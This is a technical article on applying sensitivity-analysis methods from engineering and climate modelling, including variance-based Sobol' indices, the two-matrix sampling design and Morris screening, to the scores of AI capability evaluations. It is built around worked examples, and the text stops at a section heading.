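# Uncertainty quantification methods from engineering and climate modeling applied to AI evaluations

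## What is being carried over from simulators to AI evaluations

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a system's inputs influence its outputs. Engineers, hydrologists and climate scientists use it mainly on simulators, which are computer programs that imitate a real system, such as a river basin or a nuclear reactor, usually by solving equations for its internal processes. A simulator needs many inputs whose values nobody knows exactly, and one run can take hours. Users want to learn, from a limited number of runs, how far they can trust the output and which uncertain inputs are worth studying further.

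An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Evaluators face a difficulty similar to that of simulator users, because the score depends not only on the model but also on the wording of the prompt, the software around the model, the time or amount of text the model may use, the grader, and luck. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comment until March 2026 on a draft guide, and described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Users of simulators have worked on such practices for decades. The case for borrowing from them is that the two problems have the same mathematical form, though with some important differences.

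### A score as a function

A simulator is a function y = g(x1, x2, …, xk), where y is the output and each x is a factor. *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, 2021) counts numerical parameters, initial and boundary conditions, and choices between rival model structures as factors. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) uses a broader definition that includes any assumption the analyst decides to vary. A factor therefore need not be a physical quantity, which makes the transfer to AI possible.

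An AI evaluation fits the same notation. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine governments and the European Union, covers automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) grades a model's responses. It defines the evaluation protocol as the full set of procedures for choosing items (questions or tasks), formatting prompts, querying the model and scoring its responses. Each of these choices is a factor. Tests of agents, which are models that act repeatedly through tools, add another factor, the scaffold. This is the software that gives the model its tools, manages its context and turns its outputs into actions. A configuration is one setting of all the factors, and g assigns it a score.

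Randomness makes the match between simulators and AI evaluations slightly weaker. Razavi and colleagues note that computer experiments are typically free of noise, so the same inputs give the same output. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the observed score is better written as Y = g(x1, …, xk) + ε, where g is the average score over many reruns of one configuration and ε is run-to-run noise. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents in hundreds of configurations. Among runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt, it attributed about 54% of the variance in scores to differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

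A factor's range also means something different in AI evaluations. An uncertain parameter in a hydrological model typically represents a quantity whose true value is not known precisely, and a probability distribution over it expresses that ignorance. A prompt has no true value, and the evaluator knows exactly which one they used, so a distribution over prompts instead describes the choices another competent evaluator might have made or the prompts users will write. The formulas work under either interpretation, but the results depend on the distribution, and the right distribution is harder to determine for choices of this kind. For example, including one extremely bad scaffold will make the measured effect of scaffolds large.

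### Kinds of factor

An evaluation can combine different kinds of factors, as in the experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues. Their agents had to find and correctly operate a published specialist model to solve a scientific task, such as estimating the distance-related redshift of galaxies from images. The researchers varied the information given to the agent (four levels), its use of written reasoning (three), the instruction to check its answer (four), the time limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes) and the size of the underlying model (three), for a total of 432 configurations.

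The time limit is a numerical factor, so an analyst can reasonably guess the score at fifteen minutes from scores at shorter and longer limits. Scaffolds and prompt wordings are categorical. There is no halfway point between two scaffolds, and a derivative with respect to "scaffold" has no meaning. The information levels fall between numerical and categorical, because each level adds to the one before, but the amount added has no unit.

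Randomness in an evaluation score comes from the choice of questions as well as from the model's sampling. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of its statistical guidance, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimating generalized accuracy involves treating the test questions as a random sample instead of as fixed. This increases the uncertainty, so two models with clearly different benchmark accuracies may not clearly differ in generalized accuracy.

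Evaluators cannot control some factors. A model's training data may have included the test questions, which can raise its score, and an outside tester usually cannot remove that exposure. Future users will also create conditions that no tester has anticipated. Saltelli and colleagues warn that an analysis does not explore the uncertainty in any assumption outside its chosen set of factors, and for AI evaluations that unexplored uncertainty may be substantial.

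Whether the model itself counts as a factor depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that a model's fit with a particular scaffold is part of the signal for a buyer choosing a complete system. The same fit is error for someone ranking the underlying models.

### A worked example

Take an invented evaluation with three factors: the prompt X1, the scaffold X2 and the token budget X3, which is the amount of text, counted in word fragments, that the model may use. Each takes the value −1 or +1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The score in percentage points is

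score = 60 + 2·X1 + 6·X2 + 3·X3 + 4·X2·X3

with no run-to-run noise. The last term is an interaction, the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. Eight configurations are possible.

| Scaffold X2 | Budget X3 | Score with prompt X1 = −1 | Score with prompt X1 = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 53 | 57 |
| +1 | −1 | 57 | 61 |
| −1 | +1 | 51 | 55 |
| +1 | +1 | 71 | 75 |

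Uncertainty analysis measures how much the score varies. Here, the scores have a mean of 60, a range from 51 to 75 and a standard deviation of about 8 points. Sensitivity analysis identifies which factors cause that variation. Saltelli and colleagues found researchers in many fields doing uncertainty analysis and calling it sensitivity analysis. An evaluator who reports only "60, give or take 8" tells readers that the score is uncertain but not which factors make it so.

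The textbook chapter *Sensitivity Analysis* lists three common purposes for the method, each needing a different answer. One is factor prioritisation, which ranks the factors by their influence on the output so that an analyst knows where better information would help most. In the example, moving the scaffold from −1 to +1 raises the score by 12 points on average over the settings of the other factors, compared with 6 for the budget and 4 for the prompt. An evaluator who can test only one factor thoroughly should pick the scaffold.

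Factor fixing identifies factors that can safely be held constant. The prompt is the candidate here because it shifts every score by 2 points above or below the average, regardless of scaffold and budget. Fixing a factor always requires a tolerance for how large an effect can be ignored, since a 2-point shift that is harmless when two models are 15 points apart can decide the comparison when they are 1 point apart.

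Factor mapping starts from a result and identifies the settings that produce it. Suppose a developer claims that the model scores below 70. The claim holds in six of the eight configurations and fails in the two where the scaffold and the budget are both at +1. For a safety threshold, this is often the most useful kind of answer because it identifies the conditions under which the claim fails.

### Why changing one factor at a time fails

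The obvious way to study the example, changing one factor at a time from a baseline and resetting it before changing the next, underestimates the factors' combined effect. With all three factors at −1, the score is 53. Changing the prompt adds 4 points, changing the scaffold adds 4, and raising the budget subtracts 2. Adding these changes to the baseline predicts a score of 59 for all three together, but the true score is 75.

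Starting from this baseline causes worse problems than the error in the total. It makes the prompt and the scaffold look equally important, although the scaffold matters three times as much on average. It also makes a larger budget look harmful, although the larger budget adds 14 points with the other scaffold. None of the four configurations tested scores above 57, so the developer's claim about 70 looks safe. An analyst who starts with every factor at +1 overestimates the combined effect instead of underestimating it. The separate changes are −4, −20 and −14, which predict a score of 37 for a configuration that scores 53.

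Local analysis examines changes around a single baseline, while global analysis varies all the factors together over their whole ranges and so can detect interactions. Local analysis is adequate when the function is linear, because each factor then has the same effect everywhere. Nobody knows in advance whether the function is linear for an evaluation, and there is evidence against it. Wiedmann and colleagues found that extra time helped only when the agent had enough information, or a capable enough model, to use it. The invented interaction between scaffold and budget follows the same pattern.

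The problem grows with the number of factors. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric proof, in which all combinations of the inputs form a cube with sides of length one. Steps of one half from the centre, one factor at a time, reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so all the points lie on or inside the ball that just fits in the cube. With three factors, the ball fills about half the cube's volume. With ten, it fills less than a quarter of one percent. This proof applies only to numerical factors, but coverage of categorical factors can be measured by counting configurations. In the grid of 432 configurations above, changing one factor at a time from a fixed baseline would visit 13, or 3%.

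Practice in the simulator fields has often ignored this. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas and found that 42% failed to explore the space of their factors properly. They were not especially strict, since they accepted as global any method that repeats one-at-a-time steps from many starting points, such as Max Morris's screening method. In the 2017 preprint of the review, they suggested why modellers vary one factor at a time from a baseline. Modellers trust the baseline, they can tell what caused a change in the output, and the program is less likely to crash near familiar settings. Saltelli and colleagues also suspected that modellers avoid an honest analysis because it can produce an inconveniently wide range of results. AI developers could be tempted for the same reasons.

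### What "credible" could mean

A score is credible in the modest sense if rerunning the same configuration gives roughly the same number. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested this on 15 retail customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a test of agents that deal with simulated customers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 tasks in one run and 13 in a full rerun with the same configuration, even with the randomness setting at zero. The same experiment compared four scaffolds, and the largest gap between scaffolds for any one model was four tasks, only twice the gap between the identical runs. With so few tasks, it is hard to tell how much of one model's gap comes from the scaffold, but one scaffold came last for all three models, which is less likely to happen by chance alone.

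A score can be repeatable and still depend heavily on an arbitrary choice. A more demanding sense of credibility is stability under reasonable choices, meaning that another competent evaluator using a different prompt or scaffold would reach the same conclusion. Hardy and colleagues observe that a system may behave consistently within one scaffold while its rank depends heavily on that scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled comparison on a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, treats results from one scaffold as "scaffold-conditional point estimates, not model properties". *We need a Science of Evals*, by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, frames the issue as coverage and calls the coverage of a single-prompt evaluation minimal. Global sensitivity analysis addresses this sense of credibility most directly.

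Not every evaluator wants stability, however. Apollo Research notes that evaluations often aim at the upper limit of what a model can do, and NAAIMES advises that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about its capability. When the aim is to find that upper limit, the relevant number in the worked example is the maximum, 75, rather than the average, 60. Sensitivity analysis still helps by showing which factors to adjust, but the variance of the score then does not measure uncertainty about the answer.

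The most ambitious sense is that a result holds for use outside the test. NAAIMES calls this external validity and notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' evaluations to demonstrate it, alongside internal validity and reproducibility. Varying the factors of a test cannot establish external validity. The analysis in the worked example would come out the same even if all eight configurations used tasks unlike anything a user would ask for. The corresponding problem in simulators is structural error, the gap between model and world that remains at the best settings.

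### Two separate histories

According to Razavi and colleagues, sensitivity analysis grew out of the design of experiments, a set of statistical techniques from the early twentieth century for expensive, noisy laboratory and field work. As computers spread in the 1970s and 1980s, researchers adapted these ideas to simulators, whose outputs had no noise. Morris published his screening method in 1991, and Ilya Sobol' set out the full variance-based framework in 1993. AI evaluations are both expensive and noisy, so in that respect they are more like field trials than simulators. Methods that assume a noise-free function need repeated runs or some other correction before they can be applied to AI evaluations.

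*Position Paper* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) argues that machine learning developed largely apart from sensitivity analysis and came up with similar methods separately. Variance-based sensitivity analysis builds on Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 method for splitting a function into terms for single inputs, pairs of inputs and so on. Machine-learning researchers later redeveloped part of this decomposition as partial dependence plots, which show how a prediction changes with one input. Many who use the decomposition itself do not know of its roots in sensitivity analysis. Ablation analysis, which changes the settings of a learning algorithm step by step, closely resembles one-factor-at-a-time testing.

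Scholbeck and colleagues also write the machine-learning process as a chain of functions. One of them takes the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training such as the learning rate, and returns the estimated error of the trained model. This function is close to the score function above, but it varies how a model is trained, while an evaluator varies how a finished model is tested. The claim that machine learning and sensitivity analysis developed largely apart seems right, though the paper supports it with chosen examples rather than a citation count and cites exceptions, including applications of Morris's and Sobol's methods to hyperparameters. On their account, machine learning partly missed the practice of stating the purpose first, choosing a measure that fits it, and screening many factors with a few runs before using more runs on the factors that matter. Razavi and colleagues,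 however, describe sensitivity analysis, their own field, as still defined largely by method rather than purpose.

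## Variance-based indices: definition, estimation and cost

Variance-based sensitivity analysis measures a factor's influence by the share of the output's variance that the factor accounts for. In the worked example, the score has a standard deviation of about 8 points, or a variance of 65 points squared. The method divides this variance among the prompt, the scaffold, the token budget and their interactions. The shares have exact definitions, but estimating them can take from eight runs to several hundred thousand, depending mainly on whether the factors have a few distinct levels and how noisy the score is.

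### Splitting the score into terms

The method rests on the Hoeffding–Sobol' decomposition, which rewrites a score function as an overall average plus one term for each factor, each pair of factors and each larger group. Let E[Y | X2] stand for the average score at a given scaffold setting, with everything else varying. The terms are

g0 = E[Y]

g2(X2) = E[Y | X2] − g0

g23(X2, X3) = E[Y | X2, X3] − g2(X2) − g3(X3) − g0

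and likewise for the other factors and groups. Each term holds what remains after subtracting all the smaller ones. In the example, g0 is 60. Scores with the scaffold at +1 average 66, so g2 is +6 there. Scores with both scaffold and budget at +1 average 73, which is 4 more than 60 + 6 + 3, so the interaction term g23 is +4. With k factors there are 2^k − 1 terms besides the average, or seven in this case, though three of the seven are zero.

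Every term averages to zero over any one of its own factors, so the terms are uncorrelated if the factors are independent. For example, at any fixed scaffold setting, g2 is constant and g23 averages to zero as the budget varies, so their product averages to zero. This would fail if large budgets came mostly with one scaffold, because the distribution of budgets would then change with the scaffold.

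The variances of uncorrelated terms add up to the variance of their sum, so Var(Y) splits into one piece per term. In the example, the pieces are 4 for the prompt, 36 for the scaffold, 9 for the budget and 16 for the interaction between scaffold and budget, for a total of 65. This result requires the inputs to be mutually independent and the square of the output to have a finite average, and the decomposition is then unique (Mazo and Tournier, 2024, *An inference method for global sensitivity analysis*).

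### Two indices for each factor

The first-order index of a factor is

Si = Var(E[Y | Xi]) / Var(Y)

For the scaffold, the two conditional averages are 54 and 66. Their variance is 36, so the index is 36/65, or 0.55. The index also equals the average share of variance that disappears when the evaluator fixes the factor. The four remaining scores have a variance of 5 with the scaffold at −1 and 53 with it at +1. The mean of those is 29, which is 36 less than the total variance of 65. The reduction depends on which setting the evaluator chooses, and standardising on the +1 scaffold removes only 18% of the variance.

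The total-order index reverses the question by fixing everything except the factor:

Ti = E[Var(Y | all but Xi)] / Var(Y)

Switching scaffolds changes the score by 4 points with the small budget and by 20 points with the large one, which gives variances of 4 and 100. Their mean is 52, and 52/65 is 0.80.

| Factor | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Scaffold | 0.55 | 0.80 |
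| Budget | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The first-order indices add up to about 0.75, and the interaction between scaffold and budget accounts for the remaining 0.25. That interaction counts in full towards the total-order indices of both factors, so the total-order indices add up to about 1.25. The prompt doesn't interact with either factor, so its first-order and total-order indices are equal.

An evaluator deciding which factor to study further can use the first-order index. Deciding which factor to ignore requires the total-order index, which, as Mazo and Tournier note, is zero only when the output does not depend on the factor at all. A first-order index of zero gives no such assurance. The manual page for SciPy's *sobol_indices*, a function in a standard Python library for scientific computing, illustrates this with a common test function:

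Y = sin x1 + 7·sin² x2 + 0.1·x3⁴·sin x1

Each input is uniform between −π and π. The input x3 has a first-order index of exactly zero, because it only magnifies the effect of x1, and that effect is positive as often as negative, but its total-order index is 0.24. A prompt that raises scores with one scaffold and lowers them equally with another would show the same pattern.

### What the analyst has to choose

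Independence between factors is often easier to arrange in an evaluation than in a simulator, because the evaluator chooses which configurations to run. It fails when some combinations are impossible, and correlated or restricted factors need other measures. A score between 0 and 100 always has finite variance. The finite-variance assumption needs more thought when the output is money spent or time taken, because a few extreme runs can account for most of the variance.

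The output must also be a single number. In *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models*, Rohr and Nardini (2025) studied a simulation of tumour growth that tracks individual cells. One output was a list of 964 numbers, the counts of four cell types at 241 time points. They computed a total-order index for each number and averaged the results, which produces one ranking but can hide a factor that matters only at certain times.

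Choosing a different summary of the output can change the ranking. *What determines the properties of Population III binaries?* (Singh and Bulik, 2026) simulated how pairs of the universe's earliest stars become pairs of black holes, under 1,152 combinations of eight modelling choices. One output was the ratio of the two black holes' masses. For the median of that ratio, the assumed starting population of stars had a total-order index of 0.93, and the efficiency with which a pair ejects its shared outer layers had an index of about 0.05. For the 90th percentile, the indices were 0.71 and 0.37. Likewise, an evaluator interested in a model's best or worst results cannot rely on indices computed for its average.

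The choice of input distribution matters most. In the worked example, each budget has a probability of one half. If the evaluator instead expected nine in ten users to choose the large budget, or only one in ten, the first-order indices would change, even with the same score function.

| Probability of the large budget | Variance of the score | Prompt | Scaffold | Budget | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
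| 0.1 | 20.8 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 65.0 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 97.6 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The prompt contributes 4 squared points of variance in every row. Its index falls from 0.19 to 0.04 only because the scaffold contributes more when large budgets are common. With only the small budget, the prompt and the scaffold are equally important. With only the large budget, the scaffold accounts for 96% of the variance. The indices also depend on the ranges chosen for numerical factors, since doubling the range of a factor with a linear effect quadruples the variance it contributes.

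A variance-based index depends on the analyst's assumptions as much as on the system, and a developer could make the scaffold look harmless by leaving out the weak scaffolds. But whether prompts matter more than scaffolds has no answer until someone specifies which prompts, which scaffolds and how often each occurs, and analysts who use this method must write those choices down. SciPy's documentation advises users to match the real distribution of the inputs. Singh and Bulik, who had no such distribution, gave every combination equal weight and stated that the weights describe their grid rather than frequencies in nature.

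The analyst can also vary the distribution and report how the indices change. In the example this requires no new runs, because all three rows of the table come from the same eight scores with different weights. But reweighting gives no information about a scaffold that nobody ran.

### The two-matrix design

When there are too many configurations to run them all, analysts estimate the indices from random samples. The direct way to estimate a first-order index is a nested loop that fixes the factor at one value, averages over many random settings of the other factors, and repeats this for many values of each factor. The two-matrix design avoids the nesting by reusing the same runs. SciPy's function and Uranie, the uncertainty software of the French nuclear research agency CEA, both use this design.

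1. Draw N random configurations from the chosen distribution and write them as the rows of a matrix A, with one column per factor.
2. Draw another N configurations independently and write them as a matrix B.
3. For each factor i, copy A and replace column i with column i of B. Each row of this mixed matrix, AB(i), differs from the same row of A in factor i at most.
4. Run the evaluation on every row of A, of B and of the k mixed matrices. This takes N + N + kN = N(k+2) runs.
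5. Combine the scores, using these averages over the N rows:

Ti ≈ average of ½·[score of A − score of AB(i)]² / Var(Y)

Si ≈ average of [score of B] × [score of AB(i) − score of A] / Var(Y)

Suppose the first row of A in the worked example is (−1, −1, +1), which scores 51, and the first row of B is (+1, +1, −1), which scores 61. The mixed rows are (+1, −1, +1), (−1, +1, +1) and (−1, −1, −1), with scores of 55, 71 and 53. Half the squared difference from 51 is 8 for the prompt, 200 for the scaffold and 2 for the budget. Averaged over many rows, these values approach 4, 52 and 25, the numerators of the three total-order indices.

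The total-order formula works because half the expected squared difference between two independent draws from a distribution equals its variance. Each row of A matches the same row of AB(i) on every factor except i, so the two rows supply two draws of factor i with the rest held fixed. The first-order formula uses B and AB(i), which share only factor i, so their scores covary only through that factor. Subtracting the score of A removes the overall average.

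Mazo and Tournier attribute the squared-difference formula to a 1999 paper by Jansen. A university handout, *Saltelli Algorithm*, contrasts it with an older version that multiplies the two scores and then subtracts the squared mean. The advantage of squared differences is clearest when a factor has no effect. In a noise-free simulator, A and AB(i) give identical scores for such a factor, so the estimate is exactly zero for any N. The product version subtracts one large estimate from another, and the two cancel only approximately, so it can give a negative index, which is impossible for a share of variance.

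### How many runs the estimates need

The error of a random-sampling estimate shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many runs. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) reports that estimating one input's index to within 10% can take 10,000 runs. Quasi-random sequences, which spread points more evenly than random draws, sometimes cut the number of runs by a factor of ten.

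SciPy's test function shows roughly how accurate the estimates can be under good conditions. It has three inputs, and its exact indices can be calculated from the formulas in Mazo and Tournier. With N = 1,024, or 5,120 runs, all six of SciPy's estimates are within 0.005 of the exact values. The manual still recommends an N of at least 4,096 for three inputs, or 20,480 runs.

Researchers have looked for designs that need fewer model runs. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2020), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, compared designs on test functions with known indices. The two-matrix design did better than designs with more matrices, and concentrating runs on the most important factors improved the results further. How estimators rank depends on the test functions, the number of inputs and the sampling method, though Jansen's formula is regularly among the more accurate.

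Real simulators can be much more demanding than test functions. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of environmental models* (Sarrazin, Pianosi and Wagener, 2016) examined three river models with 5, 13 and 50 uncertain parameters. The output was a score for how well the simulated flow matched the observed flow, which makes the study unusually close to an AI evaluation. The study measured the stability of its results by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing runs at random from those already made and recomputing the indices each time.

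They separated three goals that an analyst may have and judged convergence differently for each. They considered the index values settled when every 95% confidence interval was narrower than 0.05, and the ranking settled when the important parameters moved by less than one place on average between redraws. They considered screening, which separates influential from negligible parameters, settled when the intervals for the weak parameters were narrower than 0.05. For total-order indices, they needed the following numbers of runs.

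| River model | Ranking | Screening | Index values |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyMod, 5 parameters | 3,500 | not applicable, as all matter | 350,000 |
| HBV, 13 parameters | 112,500 | 262,500 | 450,000 |
| SWAT, 50 parameters | 130,000 | 208,000 | more than 520,000 |

A common textbook value, N = 1,000, would have meant 15,000 runs for the 13-parameter model, too few for any of the three goals. Sarrazin and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of parameters and the number of runs needed. They suspected that the number of runs also depends on how close the indices are to each other, since two factors of nearly equal importance are hard to rank. They concluded that analysts should check convergence in each case instead of relying on a general rule.

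The screening figures probably overstate what a user would need today. Sarrazin and colleagues used a product estimator, and the cut-offs that passed their validation test were negative, at −0.008 and −0.004. An estimator based on squared differences cannot produce negative values and is most precise for factors this weak. The study does not show how much less a user would need with it.

Their validation test is worth copying. They fixed all the parameters that screening had labelled negligible, reran the model with the others varying, and compared the new distribution of outputs with the original one. Many analysts treat a parameter as negligible if its index is below 0.01. In the 50-parameter model, that cut-off failed the test because the discarded parameters had a noticeable effect when fixed together. A dozen minor prompt and formatting choices that an evaluator plans to ignore could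 likewise have a noticeable combined effect.

Linear regression takes less computation and is an option when the function is close to linear, because the squared standardised coefficients then approximate the first-order indices. Iooss and Lemaître tried it on a simple flood model with 100 runs. A linear fit explained 98% of the variance in the height of the overflow but only 70% of the variance in the cost of the dyke, which jumps when flooding occurs. They warned that a different sample of 100 could give noticeably different indices. Users can at least tell when the approximation is unsafe from the share of variance the fit leaves unexplained.

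An AI evaluation with eight factors and N = 1,000 requires 10,000 runs. If each run covers 100 items, that is a million graded answers. This may be feasible for short multiple-choice questions, but agents that work on each task for ten minutes would need about 19 years of running time, which is practical only for a developer with thousands of parallel machines.

### Complete grids need no sampling

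Many evaluation factors are categorical and have few levels, so an evaluator can sometimes run every combination. The indices can then be calculated from ordinary averages over a finite table, with no sampling error from the choice of configurations. In the worked example, eight runs give exact indices this way. For the same problem, the two-matrix design with N = 100 would use 500 runs and still have a standard error of about 0.13 on the scaffold's total-order index.

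Singh and Bulik used this approach on a larger scale. Their eight modelling choices had two to four levels each, for a total of 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 1,152 combinations. They computed all 255 terms of the decomposition directly, without assuming any curve between the numerical levels. A two-matrix design with 1,152 runs would allow an N of only 115. For the median eccentricity of the black holes' orbits, the total-order index was 0.84 for the starting population and 0.75 for the strength of the kick that a black hole receives at birth. The two add up to far more than 1, so interactions must account for a large part of the variance. Two other choices had indices below 0.01 for all ten outputs.

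Each added factor multiplies the number of runs a complete grid needs. Ten factors with three levels each make 59,049 combinations, compared with 12,000 runs for a two-matrix design with N = 1,000. The results are also exact only for the chosen levels, so a grid with time limits of 5, 10 and 20 minutes doesn't show what happens after an hour. The grid also has to be complete, because missing combinations usually make the factors dependent on one another. Singh and Bulik had this problem when they studied only black holes that eventually merge, since 99 of their combinations produced none. They used a different measure for that part of the analysis.

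### Run-to-run noise

The formulas so far assume that rerunning a configuration gives the same score. Suppose each run of the worked example covers 100 items and the answers are independent. If the chance of a correct answer is p on every item, the percentage score has a variance of 100·p·(1 − p) points squared. This is 24 when p is 60%, and it averages about 23 over the eight configurations. For repeated runs on one fixed set of items, this variance is an upper limit. For example, a model that always solves the same 60 items and always fails the other 40 has no run-to-run noise.

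Fresh noise in each run affects the two indices differently. In the total-order formula, A and AB(i) now differ by their noise as well as by factor i, and half the expected squared difference grows by the full noise variance σ². The variance of the observed scores in the denominator also grows by σ². The expected estimate becomes

estimated Ti = (Ti·V + σ²) / (V + σ²)

where V is the variance due to the factors. For the prompt, this is (4 + 23)/(65 + 23), so its estimated index rises from 0.06 to about 0.31. The budget rises from 0.38 to 0.55 and the scaffold from 0.80 to 0.85. First-order indices move the other way. Independent noise adds nothing on average to their numerators, so the scaffold's first-order index falls from 0.55 to 0.41.

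The combined effect looks like interaction between factors. The prompt now has a first-order index of about 0.05 and a total-order index of 0.31, so an analyst who trusted the formulas would conclude that it interacts strongly with the scaffold or the budget. Even a factor with no effect would receive a total-order index of 0.26. The bias could be worse in real agent tests. At the noise level that Wiedmann and colleagues found in their coding agents, the two-matrix formula would give an irrelevant factor a total-order index of about 0.54. Adding rows does not remove the bias, because the estimate converges to the wrong value as N grows.

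Replication is the simplest remedy. Running every configuration R times and averaging the scores divides the noise variance by R. With ten runs each, the prompt's estimated index falls to 0.09, close to its true value, but the analysis takes ten times as many runs. Rohr and Nardini ran their stochastic tumour simulation ten times for each of the 5,445 parameter combinations in their grids, a total of 54,450 simulations. Using 1,000 independent items instead of 100 has the same effect as ten runs.

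Subtracting the noise variance σ² takes far fewer runs. The evaluator runs the rows of A a second time, which increases the design only from N(k+2) to N(k+3) runs, and estimates σ² as half the average squared difference between each row's two scores. Subtracting this estimate from both the numerator and the denominator of each total-order index removes the bias. But the noise still scatters the corrected estimates. With N = 100, or 600 runs, the prompt's corrected index would average 0.06 with a standard error of about 0.07, so the evaluator could not tell it from zero, and some samples would give a negative value.

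Sharing random seeds can also reduce the scatter. If A and AB(i) use the same random numbers in a given row, any effect those numbers have on both scores cancels in the difference. The seed should change from row to row so that the result does not depend on a single draw, and the denominator still needs the correction for noise. With language models, this works best for the parts of a test that the evaluator controls, such as which items appear, in what order, and how a simulated customer behaves. It works less well for the model's own sampling, because changing the prompt alters the probabilities of the next words, and the two answers diverge after the first different word. An outside tester may also be unable to make a hosted model repeatable, as the reruns of the customer-service tasks showed.

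Noise also affects indices computed from complete grids. With one run per configuration, it adds half of σ² to the total-order numerator of a two-level factor and three quarters of σ² to that of a four-level factor, so it exaggerates the importance of factors with more levels the most. Singh and Bulik did not separate this noise from their simulated results. With two million simulated star pairs per combination, it was probably small for most of their outputs, but 61 combinations produced fewer than ten merging pairs, too few for a reliable median.

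When the factors have few levels, a repeated grid is far less affected by noise than a two-matrix design with the same number of runs. The 600 runs above would cover each of the worked example's eight configurations 75 times. Every run would then contribute to the estimate of every effect, and averaging would reduce the noise before anything is squared. Once the remaining noise is subtracted, the standard error of the prompt's index would be about 0.01 instead of 0.07.

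## Morris screening

Morris screening separates the factors that matter from those an analyst can ignore, without estimating shares of variance. It is meant for evaluations with many factors and slow runs, whereas a complete grid suits those with a handful of factors and the two-matrix design suits those with fast runs. For the evaluation with eight factors and 100 ten-minute agent tasks per run, a typical screening takes 90 runs, or about two months of running time instead of 19 years.

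Max Morris presented Morris screening in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. The method does not assume that only a few inputs matter, that the output always moves in one direction as an input rises, or that a simple polynomial fits the simulator.

### Trajectories and elementary effects

The method changes one factor at a time, but from many starting points instead of a single baseline. An elementary effect is the change in output from one step, divided by the size of the step:

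di(x) = [g(x with xi raised by Δ) − g(x)] / Δ

The procedure has five steps.

1. Scale every factor to run from 0 to 1 and choose p equally spaced levels. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, describe an even p with Δ = p/[2(p − 1)] as a convenient choice. With four levels, the step is two thirds of the range.
2. Pick a random starting configuration and run it.
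3. Move one randomly chosen factor by one step and run again. Leave that factor where it is, move another, and continue until every factor has moved once. This path is a trajectory. Its k + 1 runs give one elementary effect for each of the k factors.
4. Repeat from new random starting points until there are r trajectories, which takes r(k + 1) runs.
5. Summarise each factor's r elementary effects by their mean μ, the mean of their absolute values μ*, and their standard deviation σ.

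Iooss and Lemaître cite textbook advice to set r between 4 and 10, while Campolongo and colleagues recommend 10 to 50. They also suggest generating 500 to 1,000 candidate trajectories and running only the ten or so that are farthest apart, which covers the space better without adding runs.

In the worked example, each factor has two levels, so a step covers the whole range and the elementary effect is the change in score from −1 to +1. Suppose a trajectory starts at (−1, −1, +1), which scores 51. Moving the scaffold to +1 gives 71, an effect of 20. Moving the budget down to −1 then gives 57, an effect of 14 when measured from −1 to +1. Moving the prompt to +1 gives 61, an effect of 4. A second trajectory might start at (+1, +1, −1), which scores 61. Moving the scaffold, budget and prompt in turn gives 57, 55 and 51, so their effects are 4, −2 and 4. These two trajectories happen to include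 every elementary effect the function can produce.

| Factor | Possible effects | μ | μ* | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Scaffold | 4 or 20 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Budget | −2 or 14 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

### Reading the three measures

A factor with μ* near zero is a candidate for fixing at a single value. If μ* is large and σ is small, the factor has nearly the same effect everywhere, as the prompt does. When σ is comparable to μ*, the effect depends on where the step starts. Either a curved effect or interaction with other factors could cause this, and *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) points out that the method cannot tell which. The scaffold and the budget have only two levels and so cannot show curvature, which means their σ of 8 must come from interaction.

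Iooss and Lemaître screened their flood model, which has eight inputs, using five trajectories and a total of 45 runs. For the height of the overflow, σ was far below μ* for every influential input, which suggests a nearly linear function. For the cost of the dyke, σ and μ* were of similar size. Their linear fits also suggested that the overflow function was closer to linear than the cost function. Three inputs affected neither output in the screening, so they fixed those inputs before doing more computationally demanding analyses.

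Morris originally used μ and σ. Positive and negative effects cancel in μ, so a prompt that adds 10 points with one scaffold and removes 10 with another has a μ of zero. An analyst can catch this from a large σ, but must then read a separate plot for every output. Campolongo and colleagues introduced μ* so that a single number could rank the factors. On a test function with 12 inputs, μ was close to zero for most of them, including some influential ones, while μ* correctly identified the influential ones as important. Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect, but μ can be calculated from the same runs to recover it. In the example, the budget's μ of 6 is smaller than its μ* of 8, so a larger budget must sometimes lower the score.

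### How well screening reproduces variance-based rankings

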